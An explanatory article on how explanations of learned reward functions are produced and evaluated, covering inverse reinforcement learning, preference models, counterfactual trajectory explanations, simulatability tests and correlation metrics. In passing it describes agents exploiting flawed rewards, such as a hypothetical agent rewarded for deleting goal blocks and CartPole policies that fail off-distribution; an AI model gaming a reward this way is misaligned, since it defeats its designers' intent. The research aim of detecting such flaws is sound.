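# Evaluating methods that explain learned reward functions

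## Learned reward functions and the explanations given of them

A learned reward function is a model that assigns a number to an AI system's behaviour. Its developers fit it to human demonstrations or judgements instead of writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from these numbers by trial and error, shifting its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. Most learned reward functions are neural networks, which contain no rule that a person could simply read, so researchers have devised methods for explaining them. These explanations also need testing, because they can be wrong, or correct but useless.

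### Learning a reward

The usual formal setting has states, actions and a rule for how one state follows another. In a driving simulator, the state might hold the position and speed of every car, and the actions might be turns of the wheel. The reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s; some versions also depend on the next state, s′. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with each successive reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, which is less than one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the environment supplies everything in this setting except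 R. A person has to supply R. For a simulated walking robot, a researcher can write R as a sum of terms for staying up, moving forward and saving effort, but nobody knows how to write such a formula for "drive considerately" or "answer helpfully".

One way around the difficulty is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstrations and searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, for example, because it makes every behaviour optimal. A common remedy, the maximum-entropy method, assumes that the expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of that trajectory's total reward, and picks the reward function that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. This narrows the choice but does not guarantee that the method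 recovers the expert's own reward function.

The other main source is preferences. Annotators look at two trajectories, A and B, and say which they like better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links those choices to rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

where R(A) is the total reward along A. Only the gap matters. Equal totals give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both totals changes nothing, so a reward of 4 on its own tells a reader nothing about whether people liked the behaviour.

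Developers of language models use the same formula with written responses in place of trajectories, and they call a learned reward function that scores responses to prompts a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to replace a language model's word-predicting output layer with one that produces a single score, then train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. The makers of InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, trained such a reward model on human rankings and then tuned the language model to score highly on it. Yu and colleagues say this has become standard practice.

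### Why the result needs inspection

*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, traces flawed rewards to the surplus of solutions just described, to wrong assumptions about how rational the expert is, and to human values that vary between people and change with time and context. Flawed rewards also come from coincidences in the data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a system that watches a human driver. The brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the system comes to reward braking when the light is on, even though the light has nothing to do with why the driver brakes.

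Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, produced an example of such a flaw in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must balance a pole. Their true reward had two conditions: the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. They generated trajectories with random actions and used a program to label preferences according to the true reward. With random actions the pole usually falls long before the cart runs off the track, so the data contained almost no information about the second condition, and the learned reward function did not include it. Policies trained on that function still scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting positions. When Kalra and Brown started the cart at the edge of the permitted track, the average score fell to 7.7, against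 172 for policies trained on the true reward. They call this silent misalignment because running the policy under ordinary conditions does not reveal the problem.

Training a policy and watching it is the obvious way to check a learned reward function, but it misses some flaws. It also takes a lot of compute, and when the policy does badly, the engineer cannot tell whether the reward function or the training is at fault. Researchers can measure the distance between a learned reward function and the true one only if they already have the true one, in which case they did not need to learn it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, add that people often want to reuse a learned reward in new environments, and nobody can train and test a policy in all of them.

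Michaud and colleagues give a more hopeful reason for inspecting the reward directly, which is that goals may be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. A passenger in a strange city cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that the car will get there. They expect this difference in complexity to grow as systems become more capable, though this is a conjecture. Inspecting the reward is also useful once a policy is running. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that a person who can see the gaps in what a robot has learned will teach it more efficiently. Wehner imagines a cycle in which people read an explanation, find a flaw and supply new demonstrations to correct it.

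### Kinds of explanation

A saliency map marks the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. Michaud and colleagues made saliency maps for Atari video games by blurring one patch of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. The prediction was most sensitive to the ball in Breakout, which is reasonable, and to the score display in Seaquest. The Seaquest score changes in the same frame in which the player earns a point, so a network can predict reward from a change in those pixels without representing submarines or even digits. (Breakout updates its score one step late, so this method doesn't work there.) The map shows where the function is sensitive, but readers have to guess what rule it follows. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), on saliency maps for policies, accordingly treats them as a source of hypotheses.

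An example pair shows two behaviours and the reward each receives. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that receives +4 for driving straight and +2 for an alternative in which it swerves towards the other lane. A viewer may infer that the function penalises swerving or that it penalises closeness to the other lane, and one pair is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

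A surrogate is a simpler model trained to copy the learned reward function and read in its place. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos (2019) used decision trees, which reach their output through a series of branching tests. Michaud and colleagues object that the copy may leave out failures in the original. Kalra and Brown avoid this objection by learning the reward function itself as a tree from preferences, as Bewley and Lecue had done in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021). Kalra and Brown's CartPole tree has three tests and four endpoints. Before training a policy, anyone can see from the tree that small pole angles lead to a reward of 1 and that no test captures the limit on the cart's position. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues found in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) that such trees were broadly competitive with neural networks,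 but Kalra and Brown had mixed results on Atari games. Their Atari trees generally worked better when the reward was a weighted blend of all the endpoints, but a blended reward can't be traced back to a few tests.

Jenner and Gleave take a different route and rewrite the reward function into an equivalent one that is easier to look at. They add to each step's reward a term built from a function Φ of the state, which they call a potential:

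r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, nearly all the added terms cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with matching discounts. Only −Φ of the starting state remains. A policy can't influence where it starts, so the ranking of policies doesn't change in any environment. The explainer can therefore choose Φ for legibility, and Jenner and Gleave search for a Φ that brings most rewards close to zero or one that makes reward vary smoothly over time. In one test, they started with a grid that had a reward of 1 on a single goal square, then obscured it with extra rewards based on distance from the goal. The procedure recovered something close to the original reward.

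Plots of reward functions learned from demonstrations or preferences stayed noisy even after simplification. When Jenner and Gleave applied the same procedure to disguised versions of the true reward in a simulated car task, it produced clean curves. They conclude that the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors. They acknowledge that two rewards they treat as equivalent, because both have the same best policy, can differ in how easily a training algorithm finds that policy. The simplified reward may therefore not predict what training on the original will produce.

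The newest kind of explanation is a plain sentence. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and name concrete behaviours that account for the difference. An invented example is "the response restates the question before answering it". Each statement has to describe something an editor could add to or remove from a response, so it can be checked.

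### Three separate questions

Readers of an explanation can ask whether the reward function is good, whether the explanation is true of that function, and whether they learn anything from the explanation. The answers vary independently, but the questions are easy to confuse, as a case from Michaud and colleagues shows.

Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal block, placed at random in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The learned function matched it closely on ordinary moves, but a saliency map showed that its output depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. The true reward can't be computed without the picture before the move, which shows where the block was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the function gave 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and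 1 if none was. This fits ordinary play because an agent standing on the block hides it. They then tested the guess with inputs built by hand. The function returned nearly 1 when there was no goal block anywhere. When there were two blocks and the agent was on one of them, it returned nearly 0, although the true reward is 1.

Suppose one explanation of this function is "it rewards reaching the goal", and another is "it rewards any picture without a visible goal block". The first describes a sensible reward function but is false of this one. The second is the good explanation, even though the rule it describes is absurd, because it shows an engineer how the function could fail. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that deletes every goal block when touched. The learned function would reward the agent for touching it, although the true reward would be zero. Marking an explanation down because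 its rule looks foolish would penalize the method for correctly reporting a fault in the reward function.

An explanation of a learned reward function can be more or less true. When Michaud and colleagues filled the grid with goal blocks, the function's output was a large negative number, but their guess about the rule implied 0, so they restated the rule as a penalty for visible blocks. Even a true explanation may teach people little. A printout of a network's weights would be completely accurate, but almost nobody would learn anything from it. Kalra and Brown had a milder version of this problem when they learned a deeper decision tree for a task with ten handwritten digits. The tree was an accurate description of the reward function because it was the reward function, but they still found it hard to tell how the tree sorted its inputs.

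A clear and accurate explanation of a flaw in a reward function doesn't show how much the flaw matters. Michaud and colleagues trained policies on their faulty reward function in a grid with two goals. The function's values were wrong throughout the grid, but the policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The function gave a reward of about 0 for standing on a goal and slightly less than 0 for standing elsewhere, and that difference was enough to guide the policies.

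### Standards and ways of judging

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for explanations of machine-learning models in general. A claim about a model must be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that the same mechanism appears across repeated runs and when the inputs change. It must also predict what the model will do under new, specified conditions. The paper gives the example of a translation system trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A unit in the network that switches on for masculine words might be detecting doctors or detecting men, and only a sentence about a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor can show which. Similarly, the two explanations of the grid reward agree on every ordinary move but differ once someone adds or removes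 blocks.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods for interpreting networks against the standard and find that none meets all three requirements. Attention maps, which show how a network weights parts of its input, meet none. The ratings are judgements in a position paper, several of them a "maybe", and they do not cover methods made for reward functions. The requirement of prediction is the part of the standard that applies best to reward functions. The standard does not consider the reader, so a claim could satisfy it even if the people who need the claim could not understand it.

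The main ways researchers judge explanations of reward functions include intervention, quality criteria and tests with people, and each has limits. Intervention changes the input as the explanation suggests and checks whether the reward changes as expected, as Michaud and colleagues did with their blocks and as He and colleagues do by rewriting responses. This gives direct evidence about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what drives the reward, but it doesn't show whether people understand the explanation. Quality criteria are properties that a program can compute from a single explanation, such as its brevity. They are easy to apply, but a short, false explanation can score well on brevity. Tests with people measure understanding, but they require recruiting participants and using tasks small enough for them to finish.

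Wehner and colleagues use a neural network in place of a human reader, training it on the explanations and measuring how closely it predicts the rewards of trajectories it has not seen. This tests whether the explanations carry usable information about the reward function, and it needs no volunteers. Its weakness is that, in the grid example, a network trained on explanations from ordinary play could learn to predict reward only from "reaching the goal" and still predict further ordinary play perfectly.

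## Training a learner on the explanations

Anyone who understands a reward function should be able to predict, at least roughly, the reward it will give to behaviour they have not seen before. Wehner and colleagues test explanations this way, but they train a neural network on the explanations instead of asking a person to read them. The closer the network's predictions are to the learned reward function's outputs, the more informative the explanations. The choices made at each stage of the test affect what the score means.

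### The reward function to be explained

The setting is Emergency, a small simulated world that Peschl and colleagues published in 2022. A player moves around a burning building on a six-by-six grid. The building contains seven people to rescue, some obstacles and a fire extinguisher in the bottom right corner. At each step the player can move one square, interact with a neighbouring square or stand still. The player rescues a person by interacting with their square, and uses the extinguisher by standing on its square. The player, people and obstacles start in random positions, and a game lasts 75 steps.

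The true reward is +10 for each rescue and +1 for each step on the extinguisher. Rescuing everyone earns 70 points, about as much as walking straight to the extinguisher and staying there. A learned reward function that captured only one of the two terms would therefore be badly wrong.

Wehner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and recorded 1,000 of its games to stand in for human demonstrations. They then used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks against each other, a reward function and a new policy. The reward function learns to distinguish the recorded games from the new policy's games, while the new policy learns to play games that the reward function classifies as recorded. This gave the researchers a reward function to explain and a policy that could supply ordinary behaviour for the explanations.

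The learner has to predict the learned reward function's outputs, including its mistakes. The test no longer uses the true reward, so a learner that had worked out the true reward of "+10 per rescue" would score worse wherever the learned function departs from that rule.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's output would have changed if its input had been different. Wehner gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who finds out that an extra 1,500 a year in income would have secured the loan. The simplest equivalent for a reward function would be to alter a single state. But the altered state might be one that no sequence of actions can reach, and a single state can't show behaviour that unfolds over several steps. Wehner and colleagues therefore change the actions and let the environment produce the states. They define a counterfactual trajectory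 explanation, or CTE, as

{(t_org, r̄_org), (t_cf, r̄_cf)}

Here t_org is a stretch of a trajectory that the policy produced, and t_cf is an alternative with the same starting state but different actions. Each r̄ is the learned reward averaged over the steps of its stretch, so a stretch doesn't score higher just because it is long. In the earlier example of the swerving car, both drives start from the same place on the road, and +4 and +2 are their average rewards per step.

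The two cars start on the same road, so the gap in reward has to come from what each car did next, not from a difference in roads. The reader still can't tell which part of the behaviour was responsible. Several counterfactuals for the same original could help narrow it down, but Wehner and colleagues show only one so that a reader can cover more originals.

### Three ways to make a pair

A 75-step game has many starting points and a huge number of alternative continuations. Wehner and colleagues wrote two algorithms that search for pairs of stretches with a high quality value, a weighted sum of six properties that include a large difference in reward and a close resemblance between the two.

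The more thorough algorithm is Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization (MCTO), an adaptation of the tree search that game-playing programs use. It takes each state of the original game in turn as a possible starting point and builds a tree of alternatives from it. A node in the tree is a stretch of trajectory, and each branch extends the stretch by one action. An additional "stop" action ends it. Before choosing an action, the algorithm runs the following cycle ten times:

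1. Select a node that still has untried actions.
2. Add one of those actions.
3. Continue with random actions until the stretch ends, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
4. Calculate the quality value of the resulting pair and use it to update the estimates for every node along the path.

On the way down the tree, the search follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 2C √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a))

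where Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the quality value from taking action a at node s, N(s) and N(s, a) count earlier visits to the node and to the action, and C is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on the first decent option. After ten cycles, the algorithm commits to the action with the best estimate and repeats the process from there until the stretch ends. It ignores actions to which the policy gives a probability of 0.3% or less. Once it has searched from every state in the game, it keeps the pair with the highest quality value.

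Deviate and Continue (DaC) takes less computation. Starting from each state of the original, it takes three steps in a row, each time sampling from the policy an action that leads to a different state from the one the original reached. The policy then continues normally, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. DaC also keeps the best pair from the whole game, but it calculates the quality value only for finished pairs, so it can't use the value to guide the search.

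The third generator, Random, is a baseline that doesn't use the quality value. It picks a random starting state and takes random actions until it stops. Wehner and colleagues give its chance of stopping as 15% per step, whereas Wehner's thesis gives 32.5%. Both report an average length of 7.4 steps, which fits the 15% figure.

| | MCTO | DaC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to make one pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
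| Average length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Average starting step, out of 75 | 21 | 20 | 43 |

These averages come from 1,000 pairs per generator, each made with a different random weighting of the six properties. Wehner suggests that MCTO and DaC start earlier because more people still need rescuing at that point, so the player's actions affect the reward more.

For the main test, each generator makes one pair from each of 1,000 games. The learner trains on 800 pairs, and the other 200 are for testing.

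### Turning trajectories into features

The learner needs inputs of a fixed size, but the stretches vary in length, so Wehner and colleagues describe each stretch with 46 hand-chosen features. Some features count events, such as people rescued, steps on the extinguisher, and steps on which the player stood next to someone and failed to rescue them. Others record the average distance to the nearest person, the time spent in each quarter of the grid, or the length of the stretch.

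Three of these features determine the true average reward, which is ten times the number of rescues plus the number of steps on the extinguisher, all divided by the length. The learner is therefore given the most relevant concepts, which a person watching the same games would have to think of.

The choice of features also limits what the learner can discover. For example, none of the 46 features describes the obstacles. If the learned reward function depended on where the obstacles were, the learner could not represent that pattern, however clearly the pairs showed it. The evaluator would see a low score and might blame the explanations. Wehner acknowledges the related problem that summing or averaging over a stretch discards details of individual states that affect the reward.

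Wehner checked whether 46 features were too many for 800 pairs. A linear model's mean squared error on unseen pairs was 0.469 with the 10 most useful features, 0.216 with 40 and 0.217 with all 46. Adding the last six features barely increased the error, but this kind of check can't detect missing features.

### Two prediction tasks

The learner is a neural network with four layers. It takes the features of both stretches together, 92 numbers in all, and has two separate final layers, one for each task. In the single task, the network predicts the average reward of each stretch, and its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is

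L_single = (M(t_org) − R(t_org))² + (M(t_cf) − R(t_cf))²

where M is the network's prediction and R is the average from the learned reward function. In the contrastive task, the network predicts the difference between the two rewards:

L_contrastive = [(M(t_org) − M(t_cf)) − (R(t_org) − R(t_cf))]²

In an invented pair, the player starts two squares from a trapped person. In the original, the player walks over and rescues them, and the learned reward averages 3. In the counterfactual, the player wanders away, and the reward averages 1. If a learner predicts 2 for the original and 1.5 for the counterfactual, its errors are −1 and +0.5, so its single loss is (−1)² + 0.5² = 1.25. It predicts a gap of 0.5 instead of 2, so its contrastive loss is (0.5 − 2)² = 2.25.

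Suppose another learner predicts 4 and 2. Both predictions are too high by 1, which gives a larger single loss of 2, but the contrastive loss is zero because the gap between them is correct. An error that affects both stretches equally cancels out in the contrastive task. This is sensible in a game of fixed length, where adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

The contrastive layer outputs the gap directly, although the formula suggests that the network subtracts one single prediction from the other. Its output therefore need not equal the difference between the single predictions. Both tasks share the earlier layers, which train on a weighted sum of the two losses, with the contrastive loss weighted three times as heavily as the single-prediction loss. For the invented pair, that sum is 8 for the first learner and 2 for the second.

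Wehner and colleagues include both tasks because people learn from counterfactuals by comparing outcomes, but also learn from individual examples. In the thesis, Wehner varied the weight of the contrastive task relative to the single task from one-eighth to about forty and found no trend in performance on either. This shows that the tasks don't interfere with each other. Wehner takes it as a sign that the contrastive view helps a learner predict single rewards, but testing that would require a network trained without the contrastive task, and every network in the comparison trained on it to some extent.

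### Simulatability and leaked answers

The idea of judging an explanation by the predictions it makes possible comes from work on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that someone can predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped people make these predictions. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluating Explanations* that the participants learned from only 16 or 32 examples, and that many of the differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant. Pruthi and colleagues trained neural networks to make the predictions instead of people, which let them use thousands of examples.

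They illustrate the idea with graduate admissions, where the committee is the teacher and an applicant is the student. The applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, then tries to predict the next decision. If the committee gives a good reason for each past decision, the applicant's predictions should improve. A stock reason, such as the number of applications received, wouldn't help.

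In the formal version, one student trains on inputs x with the teacher's outputs ŷ, and an otherwise identical student also gets an explanation e of each output. The value of the explanations is the improvement in accuracy:

A(student trained on x, e, ŷ) − A(student trained on x, ŷ)

A is the proportion of new inputs on which the student's answer matches the teacher's. As in Emergency, the target is what the model outputs, whether or not the model is right.

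During the test, both students receive only the inputs, because an explanation can reveal the answer. Suppose the teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an explanation highlights the words that supposedly mattered. A worthless method could highlight the first word of every negative review and the second word of every positive one. A student that saw these highlights during the test could get every answer right without knowing anything about how the teacher works. A genuine explanation can also reveal the label, for example by highlighting "tedious", so a high score wouldn't distinguish a good explanation from a trick.

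Pruthi and colleagues tried a version of this trick on their own test. They marked the first tenth of each review the teacher had labelled positive and the second tenth of each review it had labelled negative. The student had access to the marks only in training, where an extra term in the loss pushed its attention towards the marked words. With 1,000 training reviews, a student based on the language model BERT matched the teacher on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for the same kind of student trained without explanations. The best real method marked the words to which the teacher paid most attention, and a student trained with it reached 93.9%. The trick made the student worse, but it would have earned a perfect score in a test that also gave the student the marks on the new reviews.

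With CTEs, the most obvious leak would be the rewards, which a learner could copy if it received them. Wehner and colleagues withhold the rewards of the test pairs, but their network still receives the original and counterfactual stretches, and MCTO and DaC chose the counterfactual partly for the reward it earned. If the original contains little that the reward function scores highly, the search will usually have found a better alternative, so the network could predict a large gap in reward without examining the counterfactual. It is unknown whether the network does this. Testing it on single trajectories that no explanation method had selected would rule out this shortcut.

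### Which learner, and how many explanations

This kind of score depends on the learner as well as the explanations. In an extreme case, an explanation that listed all of the teacher's weights would let a network with the same design copy the teacher perfectly but would be useless to a person. Pruthi and colleagues guard against this by allowing only explanations that people can read and by using students with several different designs.

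They also checked whether different students ranked the explanation methods in the same order, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement averaged 0.52 across combinations of student design and training method, and 0.95 when they changed only settings such as the learning rate and network size. Tuning the student therefore mattered little, but using a different kind of student could change the order. Wehner and colleagues also saw the order change when they replaced their network with linear regression, which learned more from DaC's pairs than from MCTO's, whereas the network had learned more from MCTO's. Since people differ from both learners far more than the learners differ from each other, neither ranking reliably shows which explanations would help a person most.

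The benefit of explanations can also shrink as the number of explained examples grows. When Pruthi and colleagues gave a student human-made highlights, its accuracy rose by 6 points with 600 training reviews but by only 2.9 points with 1,200. In a question-answering task with explanations from a model, the benefit had disappeared by 16,000 examples. With enough labelled data, a student can learn the teacher's behaviour without explanations, so useful explanations may show no benefit when the training set is large.

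Wehner and colleagues use 800 pairs throughout. Wehner accepts that nobody could show a user that many, and hopes that people would need far fewer, since they generally learn from fewer examples than networks do. But the generator that is best with 800 pairs may not be best with 20. Training the same learner on 20, 50, 100 and 800 pairs would show whether the generators' ranking changes with the number of pairs. This would take little extra work, because the pairs already exist.

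A test with few participants can fail to show whether explanation methods differ. Pruthi and colleagues had 30 crowdworkers each study 40 reviews with explanations, then predict the teacher's output on 20 more without them. Workers who had seen randomly chosen highlights averaged 75%, compared with 69% and 68% for two real methods, but individual scores varied so much that none of the differences was significant.

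Pruthi and colleagues chose the reviews in that study so that the teacher had got half of them wrong. This was a useful precaution because the teacher was right about 93.5% of reviews overall, so a worker could otherwise have done well by ignoring the teacher and simply judging each review. An evaluator of reward explanations could do something similar in a setting such as Emergency, where the true reward is known, by including many trajectories on which the true and learned rewards disagree.

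### What to compare the learner with

A learner's score is hard to interpret without another learner's score to compare it with. This comparison is straightforward for classifiers because the explanation is added to a labelled example. Pruthi and colleagues can remove the highlights from a review and still train a student on the review and its label. They also train students on random highlights to check that any benefit comes from which words the method marks.

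A CTE can't be separated in this way, because the labelled examples are the explanation. A learner with no explanations has nothing to learn from, so its predictions should be unrelated to the rewards. This baseline is still worth including to check that the scoring works, but a learner trained on almost any labelled data would beat it.

The more demanding control is a learner that gets the same number of labelled trajectories without the pairing. The 800 pairs contain 1,600 stretches, each labelled with its average reward. An evaluator could draw 1,600 other stretches from the policy's ordinary games to test whether CTEs teach more than plain examples do. Or the evaluator could shuffle the original 1,600 stretches, so that the two in each pair no longer share a starting state, and train the network on the shuffled pairs with the same two losses. Any drop in accuracy would then be due to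 breaking up the pairs, since the stretches and their rewards would be identical.

Wehner and colleagues ran neither control. Their only baseline is Random, whose pairs also share a starting state and come with rewards. Their network learns more from MCTO's pairs than from Random's, which is evidence that selecting examples carefully helps. The comparison doesn't test whether the counterfactual format helps, because both sets of pairs use it.

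The comparison is imperfect even as a test of selection, because MCTO's pairs are shorter than Random's and start earlier in the game. Wehner and colleagues also tried 30 weightings of the six properties and used the most informative weightings for MCTO and DaC, whereas Random has no weights to tune. Random pairs matched to MCTO's for length and starting time would be a fairer baseline.

Wehner and colleagues explain that they couldn't include earlier methods of interpreting reward functions because those methods don't fit their test. Their network could not train on a saliency map, for instance. It could train on unpaired trajectories, though. Training one learner on those and another on CTEs would test Wehner's argument that counterfactual pairs let a user learn more efficiently than a set of independent trajectories would.

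## Choosing a score for the learner's predictions

The evaluator needs to measure how close the learner's predictions are to the learned reward function's outputs, most obviously by taking the average error. A large average error may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the function encourages, because two reward functions can give very different numbers and still lead to exactly the same behaviour.

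### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best if games vary in length. An Emergency game always lasts 75 steps, so an extra point per step adds 75 to every total and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose instead that the player can end the game by leaving the building, and that leaving after 2 steps earns 5 points in total while staying for 10 steps earns 3. An extra point per step raises these totals to 7 and 13, so staying becomes the better choice.

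The remaining change is potential-based shaping, which Jenner and Gleave used to make reward functions easier to read. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines two reward functions as equivalent if positive scaling and shaping can turn one into the other. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies whatever the rules of the environment. The definition also covers adding a constant c in a discounted game that never ends, because shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds c to each reward. The paper cites a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that any addition other than shaping changes the optimal policies for some reward function in some environment.

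### What shaping does to a short stretch

Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Only the terms for the first and last states remain. In an endless game, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the last state's term. In a game that ends, shaping is harmless if Φ is zero in every final state.

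A stretch cut from the middle of a game keeps its end term. The two stretches in a CTE share a starting state and have the same length, so the difference between their returns becomes

G′(t_org) − G′(t_cf) = G(t_org) − G(t_cf) + γᵀ[Φ(end of t_org) − Φ(end of t_cf)]

where G is the return before shaping and G′ the return after it. The shared start removes Φ(s₀), but the potentials of the two end states stay. Wehner and colleagues use undiscounted averages as labels, which makes the cancellation less complete. When γ is below one, each state after the first also leaves a remainder of −(1 − γ)Φ in the sum.

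The end term can be large enough to reverse the order of the stretches. Suppose four stretches of equal length start in the same state and earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 in total. Let γ be 1, let the starting state have a potential of 0, and let the four end states have potentials of 6, 4, 2 and 0. The shaped totals are then 7, 6, 5 and 4. If each game continues to a final state with a potential of zero, later steps subtract the added amounts and the full totals are the same as without shaping, but the stretches stop before that happens.

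### Four scores compared

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predictions and rewards. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line when someone plots predictions against rewards. For predictions p and rewards R, with means p̄ and R̄, it is

ρ = Σ(p − p̄)(R − R̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(R − R̄)²)

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation after replacing each number with its rank. Pairwise accuracy is the proportion of pairs in which the learner gives the higher prediction to the item with the higher reward.

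Wehner and colleagues train their network on squared error but score its predictions on unseen pairs by Pearson correlation. Wehner argues that predictions that are consistently 10 too high, or too low by a factor of 7, do not change the best strategy and should not count against the learner. The table shows three invented learners predicting rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The "rescaled" learner multiplies each reward by 7 and adds 10.

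| Learner | Predictions | Mean squared error | Pearson | Rank | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 17, 24, 31, 38, 45 | 856 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Swapped | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Stretched | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 27.6 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 100% |

The swapped learner has by far the smallest error, but it is the only one that picks the wrong item as the best. Squared error can also be tiny when the predictions are completely backwards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that when ε is very small, the distance between the reward functions εR and −εR is almost zero, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

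The stretched learner has a perfect rank correlation, but it can still get the best policy wrong. Rewards accumulate over a game, so their relative sizes matter as well as their order. For example, two consecutive stretches worth 3 each earn 6, while a stretch worth 1 followed by one worth 4 earns 5. The stretched learner predicts totals of 8 and 9, so it prefers the second plan. Pairwise accuracy also ignores relative sizes, and it counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal stretches as heavily as a wrong choice between very different ones. However, it only requires the learner to choose between stretches, which is useful if the learner is a person who can't put a number on a reward.

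Pearson correlation keeps the relative sizes but ignores the scale and any added constant. Ignoring the constant is right for Emergency, which always lasts 75 steps, but would be a mistake in the game with an exit. There, an extra point per step changes the best choice from leaving to staying. The correlation between averages still stays perfect, because the extra point raises the average reward of every stretch by exactly 1, regardless of length.

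The constant also matters in the contrastive task, where the learner predicts the gap between the original and the counterfactual. Suppose the true gaps in four pairs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the learner predicts −1, 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but the learner is wrong about which stretch earned more in the second pair. Adding 2 to every gap favours the original, which no reward function equivalent to the true one would do. The network in Wehner and colleagues' test could make this error because its contrastive layer predicts the gap directly. Reporting how often the predicted gap has the right sign would reveal this error.

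Shaping affects all four scores. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, measured the effect in a simulated task where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They shaped the true reward with a potential based on distance to the goal, then compared the shaped and unshaped rewards of individual steps taken at random. Their result converts to a Pearson correlation of about 0.18, although the two functions are equivalent. Policies trained on the shaped reward averaged 12.0 points, against 9.6 for the unshaped one, presumably because the shaping gave them more guidance during training. In a robot arm task, the same comparison gives a correlation of about 0.73 on random movements and 0.98 on an expert's, so the effect depends on both the task and the behaviour in the test.

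Summing rewards over whole games before correlating them helps only if the games start and end in the same states. Gleave and colleagues tried this with an agent that moves along a line from a random starting point. Their result for two equivalent reward functions corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. Emergency also has random starting positions, and a score for the single task compares stretches from different games, so it has the same weakness.

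A network trained on the learned reward function's outputs will tend to pick up whatever shaping they contain. But a learner could get an unfairly low score if it has worked out what the function encourages without reproducing its shaping. This might happen to a person who understood the function well.

### The spread of the test rewards

Correlation also depends on how much the rewards in the test set vary. Suppose a learner's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the reward. If the rewards have a standard deviation of σ, the expected correlation is

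ρ = σ / √(σ² + 1)

This gives 0.95 when σ is 3, 0.71 when σ is 1 and 0.45 when σ is 0.5. The learner is equally accurate in all three cases.

This matters for CTEs because MCTO and DaC choose pairs partly for a large difference in reward. Wehner notes that emphasising this property widens the range of gaps in the contrastive task, and suggests that a network may learn more from larger gaps. But a wider range in the test pairs would also raise the correlation even if the learner had learned nothing extra. Two generators' scores are therefore hard to compare if each score comes from that generator's own pairs. A shared test set removes this difference, though pooling examples from several sources creates other problems.

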